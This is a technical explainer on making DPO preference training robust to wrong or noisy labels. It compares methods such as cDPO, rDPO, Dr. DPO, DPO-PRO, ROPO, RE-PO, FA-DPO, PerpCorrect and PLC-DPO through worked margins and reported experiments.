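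### What happens when the guess is wrong

In practice, ε is a guess. For the pair with p = 0.9 and a true flip rate of 20%, the best margin depends on the assumed rate as follows.

| Assumed ε | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard DPO) | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 3.89 |
| 0.30 | 0.39 | none (infinite) |

For rDPO, overestimating the noise rate is worse than underestimating it. Assuming 10% when the true rate is 20% removes part of the bias and still improves on DPO, while assuming 30% leaves no finite optimum. The clearer the preference, the smaller the overestimate needed to cause this. With p = 0.99, any assumed rate above about 20.6% is too high. This is another reason not to use the 20–40% range for annotator disagreement as ε.

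Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation. On real data they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. Those pairs contain wrong labels too, but better models still tend to score higher on them, because a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of ε + (1 − 2ε)a under random flips. The bigger problem is that rDPO is meant to correct the size of the margin, but accuracy depends only on whether the margin is positive, so margins of 1.39 and 2.20 count the same.

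Current advice favours low values of ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) suggests a practical range of 0.05 to 0.2, and Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source implementation, gives 0.1 as a typical value. But the software's default is 0, so a developer who selects the robust loss without setting ε gets standard DPO. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* listed both cDPO and rDPO, but the current list of losses includes only rDPO.

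### The original experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on writing positive film reviews. They took the first 20 tokens of reviews from IMDb and had gpt2-large complete each opening four times, which gives six pairs per opening. They used a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward. They discarded pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less, kept 10,000 of the rest for training, and flipped each label with probability 40%.

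After 1,000 training steps, rDPO had a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. DPO on the noisy labels scored 0.88, after dropping from 0.93 at step 200 to 0.72 at step 400. cDPO scored 0.83, IPO 0.82 and SLiC 0.90.

The best margins help to explain cDPO's poor results. The true preferences in this dataset are deterministic because they come from the classifier's score. At a 40% flip rate, DPO's best margin on such pairs is 0.41 and cDPO's is 0.08, so cDPO's loss pushes the model only slightly away from its starting point. The test also suits rDPO unusually well, because the flips were random, the researchers knew their rate, and no pairs were close enough for an endlessly growing margin to be a mistake.

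The same corrections had different effects on the reward model in RLHF. Ordinary RLHF on noisy labels scored 0.78, the smoothed version 0.87 and the unbiased version 0.94. Smoothing therefore helped the reward model, although it hurt DPO on the same task. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning can still use a reward model whose scores are compressed but correctly ordered, whereas in DPO the policy itself is trained to have compressed margins.

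The second test used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues without flipping any labels, so the true error rate was unknown. Both corrections assumed ε = 0.1. Chowdhury and colleagues measured each model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses and reported the percentage improvement over the starting model.

| Model and judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-large, judged by Llama-2-13B | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
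| Llama-2-7B, judged by GPT-4 | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

The methods rank in the same order as on IMDb, although rDPO had a small advantage because the researchers tuned ε for it and then used the same value for cDPO. The experiments used GPT-2, from 2019, and Llama 2, from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a current model would gain.

At least one recent test found the same ranking. In October 2026, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* compared the three losses on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using the UltraFeedback dataset with added label flips. It gave both corrections the true flip rate. After two passes through the data, the average win rate against a model trained on clean labels was 45.3% for rDPO, 40.7% for DPO and 36.8% for cDPO.

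### Soft labels: a separate probability for each pair

cDPO assumes the same doubt about every pair. If several people have judged a pair, or if a judge model reports how confident it is, the pair can carry its own soft label s, the estimated probability that people prefer response A to response B. Putting s in place of 1 − ε in the cDPO formula gives

−s log σ(m) − (1 − s) log σ(−m)

where m is the margin in favour of A. The minimum is at m = log(s/(1 − s)). If s equals the true probability p, this is exactly the Bradley-Terry margin, and a single pair is enough to define it. The double counting disappears because s replaces the yes-or-no label instead of weakening it a second time.

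*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses the same labels differently. It replaces the probability of the chosen response with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, π(A)^s · π(B)^(1−s), and swaps the exponents for the rejected response. It does the same for the reference model and ignores the normalising constants. After taking logarithms, the only change to DPO is a factor in front of the margin:

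loss = −log σ((2s − 1)m)

A certain label (s = 1) gives back DPO. An even split (s = 0.5) makes the loss constant, so the pair has no effect. The gradient weight is

(2s − 1) · σ(−(2s − 1)m)

The next table compares it with the weight under cDPO, s − σ(m).

| Soft label s | cDPO, m = 0 | Geometric, m = 0 | cDPO, m = 3 | Geometric, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
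| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.45 | 0.00 |

The methods behave alike at the start of training but differ as margins grow. cDPO treats an even split as evidence that two responses are equally good, so it pulls their margin back to zero, while the geometric loss treats it as no evidence and does not push the margin either way. For any s above 0.5, the geometric loss keeps raising the margin without limit, as DPO does, even when 30% of people prefer the other response.

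### Why accurate preferences gave worse text

The geometric loss paper simulated soft labels with PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023. Each label came from the probabilities the model assigned to "(1)" and "(2)" when asked which response was better, averaged over both orders of the responses to reduce position bias. Standard datasets contained few labels of middling confidence, so the paper created new pairs by matching the winning responses from each dataset with responses written by PaLM 2-L. It also built a dataset of about 60,000 pairs from Plasma Plan, a collection of step-by-step plans for everyday goals such as seeing a film.

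They trained a smaller model, PaLM 2-XS, and measured its win rate against responses from PaLM 2-L and GPT-4, with PaLM 2-L as judge.

| Dataset and opponent | DPO | cDPO | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful, PaLM 2-L | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Plasma Plan, PaLM 2-L | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, GPT-4 | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |

cDPO did badly at writing plans but well at predicting preferences. It had the best average accuracy when the researchers used the trained models to classify pairs. DPO's accuracy, by contrast, fell from 94% on pairs like those in training to 62% on pairs that included GPT-4's responses.

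*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* attributes this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. It illustrates the mismatch with a toy problem of 100 possible actions, in which the reward rose steadily from one end of the range to the other and the training data had two peaks, one of them among low-reward actions. cDPO fitted the preferences accurately, but its margins were too small to overcome the starting distribution, so its most probable action stayed at the low-reward peak. DPO and the geometric loss exaggerated the margins and moved probability to better actions. The language models in the experiments faced a similar problem because they always generated the most probable next token.

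A lower β might have achieved the same thing. Margins that match human preferences give the best model for a particular KL penalty, and a developer who wants the model to move further from the reference model can weaken that penalty by lowering β. On Plasma Plan, the researchers varied β for DPO, which did best at 0.1, and for the geometric loss, which did best at 0.3. They kept cDPO at 0.1, the value from the original DPO paper. cDPO lost at that setting, but it might not have lost if they had tuned its β too.

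cDPO also wasn't worse everywhere. On the original pairs from TL;DR, the dataset of Reddit summaries, it won 65.8% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred summaries, against 63.0% for DPO and 66.1% for the geometric loss. It also beat DPO by one or two points when the model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data together. Its largest losses came on data dominated by moderately confident labels, where its target margins are smallest.

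### Flipping soft labels

A further experiment flipped labels on Plasma Plan at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. DPO received flipped binary labels, and the other two losses received flipped soft labels (s became 1 − s). The figures are win rates against PaLM 2-L, and the model before preference training scored 47.7%.

| Flip rate | DPO | cDPO | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
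| 10% | 83.0% | 73.4% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 81.5% | 71.7% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 79.6% | 70.6% | 81.1% |

cDPO did worse than plain DPO at every rate, but it was already seven points behind before any flips. Most of the gap therefore has nothing to do with wrong labels. Nor does the geometric loss look especially robust. It stayed in front, yet it lost 4.4 points between 0% and 30% noise while DPO lost 3.6, and its lead shrank from 2.3 points to 1.5. With 861 test prompts and one training run per setting, differences this small could be chance.

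The researchers also tried using the known flip rate ε to replace each soft label s with its expected value after flipping, (1 − ε)s + ε(1 − s). At 30% noise, this raised the score from 81.1% to 81.8% for the geometric loss and from 70.6% to 71.9% for cDPO. Averaging removes the randomness of the flips but keeps their bias, since it multiplies every label's distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2ε. rDPO undoes the bias by moving the labels away from 0.5, but the experiment didn't include it.

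## Giving doubtful pairs less influence

cDPO and rDPO both need an assumed flip rate, and both shift the gradient weight of every pair by the same amount. Several other methods do without a flip rate by letting the weight vary from pair to pair, so that labels that look doubtful move the model less.

A formula from Qu and colleagues shows which weights would undo label noise exactly. Suppose the recorded labels favour response A with probability q, and training multiplies the loss by g_A when the label favours A and by g_B when it favours B. The best margin in favour of A is then

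m = log(q / (1 − q)) + log(g_A / g_B)

Halving a pair's weight whichever label it carries leaves its best margin unchanged, because only the ratio between the weights of the two possible labels matters. For the earlier pair with p = 0.9 and a flip rate of 20%, q is 0.74, and reaching the correct margin of 2.20 requires a label for the better response to count about 3.2 times as much as a label for the worse one. Since nobody knows in advance which response is better, most of these methods use the model's own margin as a guide.

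### Dr. DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, changed how DPO averages over pairs. With ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) as before, their distributionally robust version, Dr. DPO, minimises

loss = −β′ log( mean of e^(−ℓ(m)/β′) )

The mean runs over the training batch, and β′ is a new positive number, separate from β. Differentiating with respect to one pair's loss gives the factor by which Dr. DPO multiplies that pair's DPO gradient:

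w = e^(−ℓ(m)/β′) / (mean of e^(−ℓ(m)/β′))

Since e^(−ℓ(m)) equals σ(m), the numerator is the model's probability for the recorded label, raised to the power 1/β′. When β′ is very large, every w is close to 1 and the method becomes DPO. As β′ shrinks, training concentrates on pairs whose recorded labels already have a high probability under the model. The default value of β′ is 1.

The table works through a batch of three pairs. The gradient weight is w times DPO's σ(−m).

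| Margin m | Loss ℓ(m) | DPO gradient weight | w, β′ = 1 | Gradient weight, β′ = 1 | w, β′ = 0.5 | Gradient weight, β′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.91 | 0.09 | 2.35 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The method gives high-loss pairs less weight, although Wu and colleagues describe it as optimising against the worst case. The paper's objective maximises the log-likelihood over reweightings of the data, so training uses the most favourable reweighting, and the published code has the same sign. Textbook distributionally robust training instead uses the reweighting that makes the loss as high as possible. It would use e^(+ℓ(m)/β′), and at β′ = 1 it would give the pair at −3 a factor of 2.6. Reducing the weight of high-loss pairs is useful when labels are wrong, because a true worst case would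 put much more weight on the flipped pairs.

The best margin follows from the formula at the start of this section. Dr. DPO's weights have the ratio g_A/g_B = e^(m/β′), so for β′ above 1

m = log(q / (1 − q)) / (1 − 1/β′)

At β′ = 2, every best margin doubles. For the pair with q = 0.74, it rises from 1.05 to 2.09. This is close to the correct 2.20 only by coincidence, since clean labels would have given 4.39. When β′ is 1 (the default) or lower, the margin grows without limit in favour of whichever response is labelled as preferred more often. Dr. DPO can therefore preserve the ranking under noise, but it doesn't recover how strong the preference is.

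The method also depends on what the model has already learned. At the start of training every margin is 0 and every w is 1, so the first step is an ordinary DPO step. In tests on the 2023 model Pythia-2.8B, Wu and colleagues found that the best β′ fell as they flipped more labels, and they say β′ may need tuning for each task.

### DPO-PRO

In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) do train against a worst case, but a much narrower one. They argue that collecting more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and responses, while uncertainty about what people prefer persists. Their method, DPO-PRO, therefore takes the prompts and responses as given and allows for error only in the preference probability.

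It starts from a soft label s, the estimated probability that people prefer A to B. The true probability p may lie anywhere that satisfies

(p − s)² ≤ ρ · s(1 − s)

where ρ sets how much error to allow. The expected loss is linear in p, so the worst case lies at the edge of this range, at a distance of

δ = √(ρ · s(1 − s))

from s, or at 0 or 1 if the range reaches that far. If the model favours A, the worst case is the lowest allowed p. Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, moving a probability of δ from A to B adds δm to the loss. The same argument with the responses exchanged covers negative margins, so

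loss = sℓ(m) + (1 − s)ℓ(−m) + δ|m|

The first two terms are DPO with a soft label. The last is a regulariser that penalises large margins in either direction, most heavily when s is near 0.5. The next table shows the effect on the best margin for ρ = 0.1.

| Soft label s | DPO with soft label | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.00 |
| 1.00 | infinite | infinite |

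Any soft label between about 0.35 and 0.65 has a best margin of zero. A yes-or-no label gets no penalty, because δ is zero when s is 0 or 1. With these labels, the method reduces to standard DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing them first if a developer wants extra robustness.

When the model's margin contradicts a label, DPO-PRO increases the pair's weight, whereas Dr. DPO reduces it. For example, if s is 0.7 and the margin is −3, the soft-label loss pushes the margin up with a weight of 0.65. DPO-PRO raises this weight to 0.80 because its penalty also pushes the margin towards zero.

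### DPO-PRO at different noise levels

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small open model from 2024, on the UltraFeedback dataset. They treated a reward model's preference probabilities as the true ones and added noise at rate ε by replacing each probability s with (1 − ε)s + ε(1 − s). The table gives the share of prompts on which the same reward model scored the trained model's response above the dataset's chosen response.

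| Method | ε = 0 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

According to the paper's text, DPO-PRO led at every noise level on this measure, but at 30% noise all three versions did worse than both alternatives. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses instead, DPO-PRO led only at 60% noise.

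Both results follow from the loss. At 30% noise, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.66. DPO's best margin is then 0.66 and DPO-PRO's at ρ = 0.1 is only 0.04, while the correct value is 2.20. Like cDPO, the penalty shrinks margins that the noise has already shrunk. At 60% noise, most preferences are reversed and every soft label lies between 0.4 and 0.6, where DPO-PRO's best margin at ρ = 0.1 is zero. Its loss is therefore lowest at the reference model, and it does better than DPO because it learns almost nothing from the misleading data.

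The comparison with Dr. DPO also needs care. Kim and colleagues write its loss with the standard worst-case sign, which is the opposite of the sign in the original. If their code follows that formula, the results in the Dr. DPO row are for a different method.

Another experiment concerned a maternal health programme in India run by the nonprofit ARMMAN. Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for allocating a limited number of health workers' calls among mothers, given instructions such as favouring young and low-income women. GPT-4o-mini compared the results of each pair of functions ten times, and its votes were used to produce the soft labels. Kim and colleagues note that plain DPO beat the robust methods at zero noise, with a win rate of 55.0% against 40.0% for Dr. DPO and 35.3% for DPO-PRO. At 30% noise the order reversed, with win rates of 63.9% for DPO-PRO, 54.8% for Dr. DPO and 45.0% for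 plain DPO.

Plain DPO's lead at zero noise makes sense, because penalising confident margins hurts performance when the preferences are accurate. The 29-point rise in DPO-PRO's win rate when noise is added is harder to explain. The dataset covers only 190 instructions, so chance may account for much of it.

### ROPO: a bounded loss and a filter

DPO-PRO has nothing to work with when each pair carries a single yes-or-no label. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, designed robust preference optimisation for that case, and like Dr. DPO it relies on the model's own margin. Its loss adds a bounded term to DPO's:

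loss = c · [ℓ(m) + α · σ(−m)], where c = 4α / (1 + α)²

The number α sets how much the added term counts, and c rescales the result so that the largest gradient weight is 1. Differentiating gives the gradient weight

c · σ(−m) · (1 + α · σ(m))

At α = 14, the value used in the main experiments, the weight is 0.17 at a margin of 3, 1.00 at 0 and 0.39 at −3. A negative margin means the model's ranking contradicts the label. However negative the margin becomes, the weight stays above about 0.25, whereas under Dr. DPO it falls towards zero.

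The added term tolerates random flips for a simple reason. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, and m is the margin in favour of the correct one, the average of the term is

(1 − ε)σ(−m) + εσ(m) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(−m)

Noise rescales the term and adds a constant, but it does not move the minimum for any ε below ½. Unfortunately, the minimum is at an infinite margin for any preference above 50%, so a 51% majority is treated the same as unanimity. Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 has the same property because it maximises the mean of σ(m), which is equivalent to minimising the mean of σ(−m).

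Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly to soften this, and suggest that it may help avoid discrimination against minorities. The combined loss has a finite best margin whenever both responses have some support. For the pair with p = 0.9, that margin is about 4.8 on clean labels and 3.3 with 20% of labels flipped, so noise still changes it. Both values are above the correct 2.20.

ROPO then alternates between training on the pairs it has kept and choosing again which pairs to keep. Each pair has a weight between 0 and 1, the weights must add up to a fixed number, and training minimises the weighted loss over both the model and the weights. For a fixed model, the weighted loss is linear in the weights, so it is minimised by giving a weight of 1 to the pairs with the lowest losses and 0 to the rest. The main experiments dropped the 20% of pairs with the highest losses.

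To avoid losing the dropped prompts, the method samples three new responses from the model for each one. It pairs every new response with each of the two originals, always labels the original as better, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the data. However, the label is an assumption, and choosing the lowest loss favours pairs that the model already ranks as labelled.

In an ablation with Mistral-7B and 40% of the labels flipped, the new loss raised the win rate from DPO's 82.7% to 86.3%, and adding filtering raised it to 88.1%. On these figures, the loss contributed about twice as much as filtering, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part. With no added flips, the new loss alone scored 89.2%, slightly below DPO's 90.6%.

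With the filter, the loss no longer requires knowing ε, but a developer still has to make a similar guess about what share of pairs to drop. Liang and colleagues recommend 20%, citing noise rates of 20–30% in preference data. Those rates largely measure disagreement, so the filter may discard many sound labels. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed share is risky and suggest adapting it to the data.

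### Learning the weights

In July 2026, Qu and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a small neural network that learns how much weight to give each pair. The network takes the pair's margin m and the sum of its two implicit rewards, and outputs two numbers, a and b. The pair's weight is then σ(am + b).

Training this network is a bilevel optimisation. The inner problem trains the language model on the weighted pairs, and the outer problem adjusts the weights so that the resulting model does well on a separate objective. Qu and colleagues prove that if this objective is the DPO loss on clean labels, and the weights can take any value for each pair and label, the solution has exactly the ratio g_A/g_B that restores the correct margin. However, developers rarely have the clean labels this result requires.

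Their substitute is consistency. They translate a prompt into Chinese and back into English, which rewords it, and leave both responses alone. If the model gives one response at least a 60% chance of winning under the original prompt, that verdict becomes the target for the reworded one. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. Compute the current weights and take a trial step of weighted DPO.
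2. Measure the consistency loss after the trial step, and find the direction in which it rises fastest.
3. Shift the original model slightly along that direction and slightly against it, and compare each training pair's loss at the two points.
4. Update the weight network, then take the real training step with the new weights.

If a pair's loss rises and falls with the consistency loss, training on that pair also makes the model more consistent, so the update raises the pair's weight. If the two losses move in opposite directions, the update lowers the weight. The comparison in step 3 needs only two extra evaluations of the training loss and avoids the memory needed to differentiate through the trial step.

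On TL;DR, the learned weights separated unflipped from flipped pairs well when 20% of the labels were flipped, averaging 0.72 for unflipped pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. With 40% flipped, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41. On Anthropic's dialogue data, also with 40% flipped, they were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished the two groups. These tests used an old model, Llama-2-7B.

Qu and colleagues also tried the fixed weight σ(m), which is the weight Dr. DPO uses at β′ = 1 before dividing by the batch mean. With 30% of labels flipped on TL;DR, it beat standard DPO about as often as the learned weights did (61.5% and 61.1% of comparisons). With 40% flipped, it fell to 49.4% while the learned weights stayed at 61.1%. Learning the weights can therefore help, but the consistency objective measures only whether the model's preferences stay the same under rewording, so it would not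 detect a wrong preference that is stable.

### Hard pairs look like wrong ones

A high loss can mean that the label is wrong, or that the label is right and the model has not yet learned to prefer the chosen answer. For example, the chosen answer to a maths question might be short and correct, and the rejected one fluent but mistaken. A model that still rewards fluency might give this pair a margin of −3. DPO would then give the pair a gradient weight of 0.95, which would be harmful if the label were wrong but is appropriate here. In the batch of three pairs above, Dr. DPO at its default setting cuts the weight to 0.09, and ROPO might drop the pair altogether.

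Liang and colleagues measured how often this kind of filtering would drop pairs whose labels had not been flipped. When pairs were ranked by their loss under a ROPO-trained model, 60% of the highest fifth had flipped labels, so the other 40% would be dropped by mistake. Under a DPO-trained model, only 34% of the highest fifth had flipped labels. The loss formulas can't explain the difference, because both losses fall steadily as m rises and so rank any one model's pairs in the same order. The difference must come from training, since the ROPO model had memorised fewer of the flipped labels.

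ROPO partly protects hard pairs. The DPO part of its loss keeps their weight above zero as long as they remain in the data, and dropped prompts return with new responses. But a replacement pair does not contain the comparison that the model got wrong. The weight network of Qu and colleagues takes the sum of the implicit rewards as a second input, but it must still give a hard pair and a mislabelled pair the same weight if the two pairs have the same values for both inputs.

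Dr. DPO can keep hard pairs from losing influence only by raising β′, which also preserves the influence of wrongly labelled pairs. Wu and colleagues tested it on artificially difficult data, made by masking or replacing 5% to 15% of the tokens in Anthropic's dialogues. Dr. DPO was more accurate than DPO by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points on this data, compared with 2.6 to 4.1 points on intact text with 0% to 40% of the labels flipped.

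DPO-PRO measures doubt from the soft label instead of the loss, so a hard pair on which annotators agree keeps nearly all its influence. However, the method depends on the soft labels being accurate. If a judge model gives high confidence to the wrong response, the soft label is near 0 or 1, and the penalty that would reduce the pair's influence almost disappears.

The experiments probably make high loss look like a more reliable sign of a wrong label than it is. All four papers add noise at the same rate to easy and difficult pairs, and high loss exposes a flipped label most clearly on an easy pair. If annotators make most of their mistakes on difficult pairs, high loss will not clearly separate those mistakes from correct labels that the model also finds hard.

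## Estimating which labels are wrong

Some methods treat the correct label as a hidden variable. For each pair, they estimate the probability that the recorded label is correct, and use that estimate to weaken or reverse the label.

### RE-PO

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates whether a label is correct from the model's margin m on the pair and the annotator's reliability η, the share of that person's labels that are correct. Neither the correct labels nor the reliabilities are known, so the method alternates between estimating the two, using expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard procedure for models with hidden variables. Statisticians have used EM to estimate annotators' error rates since 1979.

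The expectation step applies Bayes' rule. A label can arise in two ways. Either the chosen response is truly better and the annotator got it right, or the rejected response is better and the annotator got it wrong. The probability that the label is correct is therefore

w = σ(m)η / [σ(m)η + σ(−m)(1 − η)]

Suppose the margin is −3 and the annotator is right 90% of the time. The first route has probability 0.047 × 0.9 ≈ 0.043 and the second 0.953 × 0.1 ≈ 0.095, so w = 0.043/0.138 ≈ 0.31. The label is probably wrong, even though it comes from a good annotator. In log-odds, the calculation is a simple addition:

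log(w / (1 − w)) = m + log(η / (1 − η))

A reliability of 0.9 adds 2.20 to every margin, so a label from this annotator is more likely wrong than right when m is below −2.20.

The maximisation step holds w fixed and makes two updates. It trains the language model on

wℓ(m) + (1 − w)ℓ(−m)

which is cDPO's loss with a separate amount of smoothing for each pair. It also sets η to the average w over the annotator's labels. If one annotator labelled three pairs with margins of 3, 0 and −3, the values of w are 0.99, 0.90 and 0.31, and η falls from 0.9 to 0.73. At that reliability, w for the last pair drops from 0.31 to 0.12. In practice, Cao and colleagues update after every batch and move η only a tenth of the way towards the new average, which would take it to 0.88 here.

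The gradient weight is w − σ(m). The table gives it for η = 0.9.

| Margin m | Probability w that the label is correct | DPO gradient weight | RE-PO gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| −3 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

RE-PO can reduce a label's influence almost to zero, but it reverses the label only if the annotator's reliability, η, falls below ½. When η is above ½, w is always greater than σ(m), so the update still pushes towards the recorded label. Cao and colleagues write that a low w reverses the update, towards the true preference, but the algebra doesn't support this for any annotator with η above ½.

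The loop as a whole minimises −log[ησ(m) + (1 − η)σ(−m)], the exact negative log-likelihood of a noisy label. Chowdhury and colleagues considered this loss but rejected it in favour of rDPO. RE-PO extends this loss by learning the flip rate, 1 − η, during training.

The method also works with other losses, by defining the probability of the recorded preference as σ(loss with the label reversed − loss as recorded). For DPO this gives σ(m). For IPO's squared loss, (m − ½)², it gives σ(2m), so the "IPO" version is a rescaled DPO. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the new objective can differ from the original for losses of this kind.

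### What RE-PO's estimates measure

The main experiments used data without annotator identities, so RE-PO treated all labels as one annotator's and learned a single flip rate. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares responses with those of a fixed opponent, RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama 3 8B. The Mistral result fell to between 30.1% and 33.4% with other starting values of η or other update speeds. Both models predate 2025. A later comparison in *PLC-DPO* found that RE-PO had no average gain over DPO.

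MultiPref records which annotator gave each label, and RE-PO used this to estimate a separate reliability for each of 227 annotators. Most of the estimates were close to 1, but some were much lower. RE-PO measures how often an annotator agrees with the model, so someone with consistent but unusual preferences would score low, as a careless annotator would. Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreement in this dataset to causes such as taste and vague prompts, so the annotators with low estimates were not necessarily careless.

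Individual cases can be more convincing. One prompt asked for the topic of a text as a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The chosen response gave the right number, then added a long series of invented exercises and answered several of them wrongly. The rejected response gave the same number and one line of explanation. RE-PO estimated the probability that this preference label was correct at 0.037.

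### FA-DPO: a flip rate for each pair

RE-PO gives each annotator a single reliability, which is the same for easy and difficult pairs. Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, uses the same likelihood but gives each pair its own flip probability, ε_x.

A logistic regression predicts ε_x from six features of the pair: the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities under the model, and implicit rewards. The gradient weight has the same form as RE-PO's, with 1 − ε_x in place of η. Here, though, ε_x can exceed ½ for some pairs, and the weight then turns negative. With ε_x = 0.7 and a margin of 0, the weight is −0.2, so training moves the model against the recorded label.

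None of the features depends on the order of the two responses. This prevents the regression from simply recovering the label from the features, but it also means that a pair has the same flip probability whichever response is truly better. FA-DPO can therefore learn that people make more mistakes on long responses, but not that they favour the longer response in a pair.

The regression trains first as a warm-up, and then training alternates between the regression and the language model. On a cleaned version of Anthropic's dialogue data with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy on clean test pairs was 97–99% with the warm-up and 77–85% without it.

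In the main tests, noise barely reduced FA-DPO's accuracy. With 40% of labels flipped in UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B reached an accuracy of 78.9%, against 65.0% for DPO. But the experiment suited the method, because the researchers chose which labels to flip using the same kind of features that FA-DPO uses. They scored each pair with a random logistic model and flipped every pair that scored above 0.8, so a pair's features completely determined whether its label was flipped. Results without added flips are better evidence of how the method handles natural errors, and they are mixed. On UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from 68.2% with DPO to 73.1% with FA-DPO, but its win rate against the starting model stayed at 67%.

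### PerpCorrect: a second model checks the labels

Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, correct the dataset before the final model trains on it. Their method, PerpCorrect, relies on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Its logarithm is the average of −log(probability) per token. For each pair they compute

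PPLDiff = log perplexity(chosen) − log perplexity(rejected)

If the average is 1.5 for the chosen response and 1.1 for the rejected one, PPLDiff is +0.4. The model assigns the rejected response a higher probability per token, which is evidence that the label is wrong.

With an untrained model this says nothing, because correct and flipped pairs both centre on zero. PerpCorrect therefore works in four steps:

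1. Train a separate surrogate model with DPO on about 50 pairs whose labels are known to be correct.
2. Compute PPLDiff for the noisy dataset and fit two bell curves to the results, one for correct labels and its mirror image for flipped ones. The relative size of the curves gives an estimate of the flip rate.
3. Take the pairs with the most extreme values, reverse the labels of those at the high end, and train the surrogate on them too. Repeat with a growing share of the data.
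4. Reverse every label whose PPLDiff lies above the point where the two curves cross.

The third step exists because the curves overlap heavily at first. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, and the curves for correct and flipped labels centre on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. They cross at 0.69. Reversing every label above that point misses 38% of the flipped labels and wrongly reverses 5% of the correct ones, leaving about 11% of the dataset wrong. If further training moves the centres to −2 and +2, the remaining error drops below 2%. Kong and colleagues estimate this error from the overlap and can pass it to cDPO or rDPO as the assumed flip rate.

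PerpCorrect had higher accuracy than DPO, cDPO and rDPO at flip rates from 10% to 40%, but this was tested on Llama-2-7B, an old model. Its estimates also assume that labels are flipped at random. Pairs that people tend to mislabel may well differ from the rest in ways that two mirror-image curves cannot capture.

### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

If two responses are equally good or equally bad, either label trains the model on a preference that doesn't exist. PLC-DPO (posterior label correction), published in August 2026, accounts for such ties as well as for correct and reversed labels. It needs no clean labels or second model, and each training step has four parts.

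**Standardise the margin.** Margins grow during training, so the method keeps a running mean and standard deviation and computes

z = (m − mean) / standard deviation

**Split the pair between three states.** Each state gets a score, to which the method adds a fixed starting weight:

- clean: z/τ_dir
- flipped: −z/τ_dir
- tied: −|z|/τ_tie

τ_dir and τ_tie default to 0.55 and 1.15. A softmax exponentiates the three scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving shares that add to 1.

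The training loss is a sum of three losses, weighted by the shares: ordinary DPO, ℓ(m); reversed DPO, ℓ(−m); and a tie loss, log(1 + e^|m|), which pulls the margin m towards zero from either side.

**Limit the correction.** The final loss is

(1 − γC) · DPO loss + γC · mixed loss

where C measures confidence. It is 0 if the three shares are equal and 1 if one state has everything. The correction strength γ is 0 for the first 7% of training, the warm-up, and later rises to 0.85.

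Suppose a pair has a margin of −0.2 when the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2. Margins this small are normal because the experiments used β = 0.01. Then z is −1.5 and, with equal starting weights, the shares are 0.004 for clean, 0.978 for flipped and 0.017 for tied. After warm-up, C is 0.97 and γC is 0.83. DPO would push the margin up with a weight of 0.55, but PLC-DPO's combined loss pushes it down with a weight of 0.26, which reverses the label.

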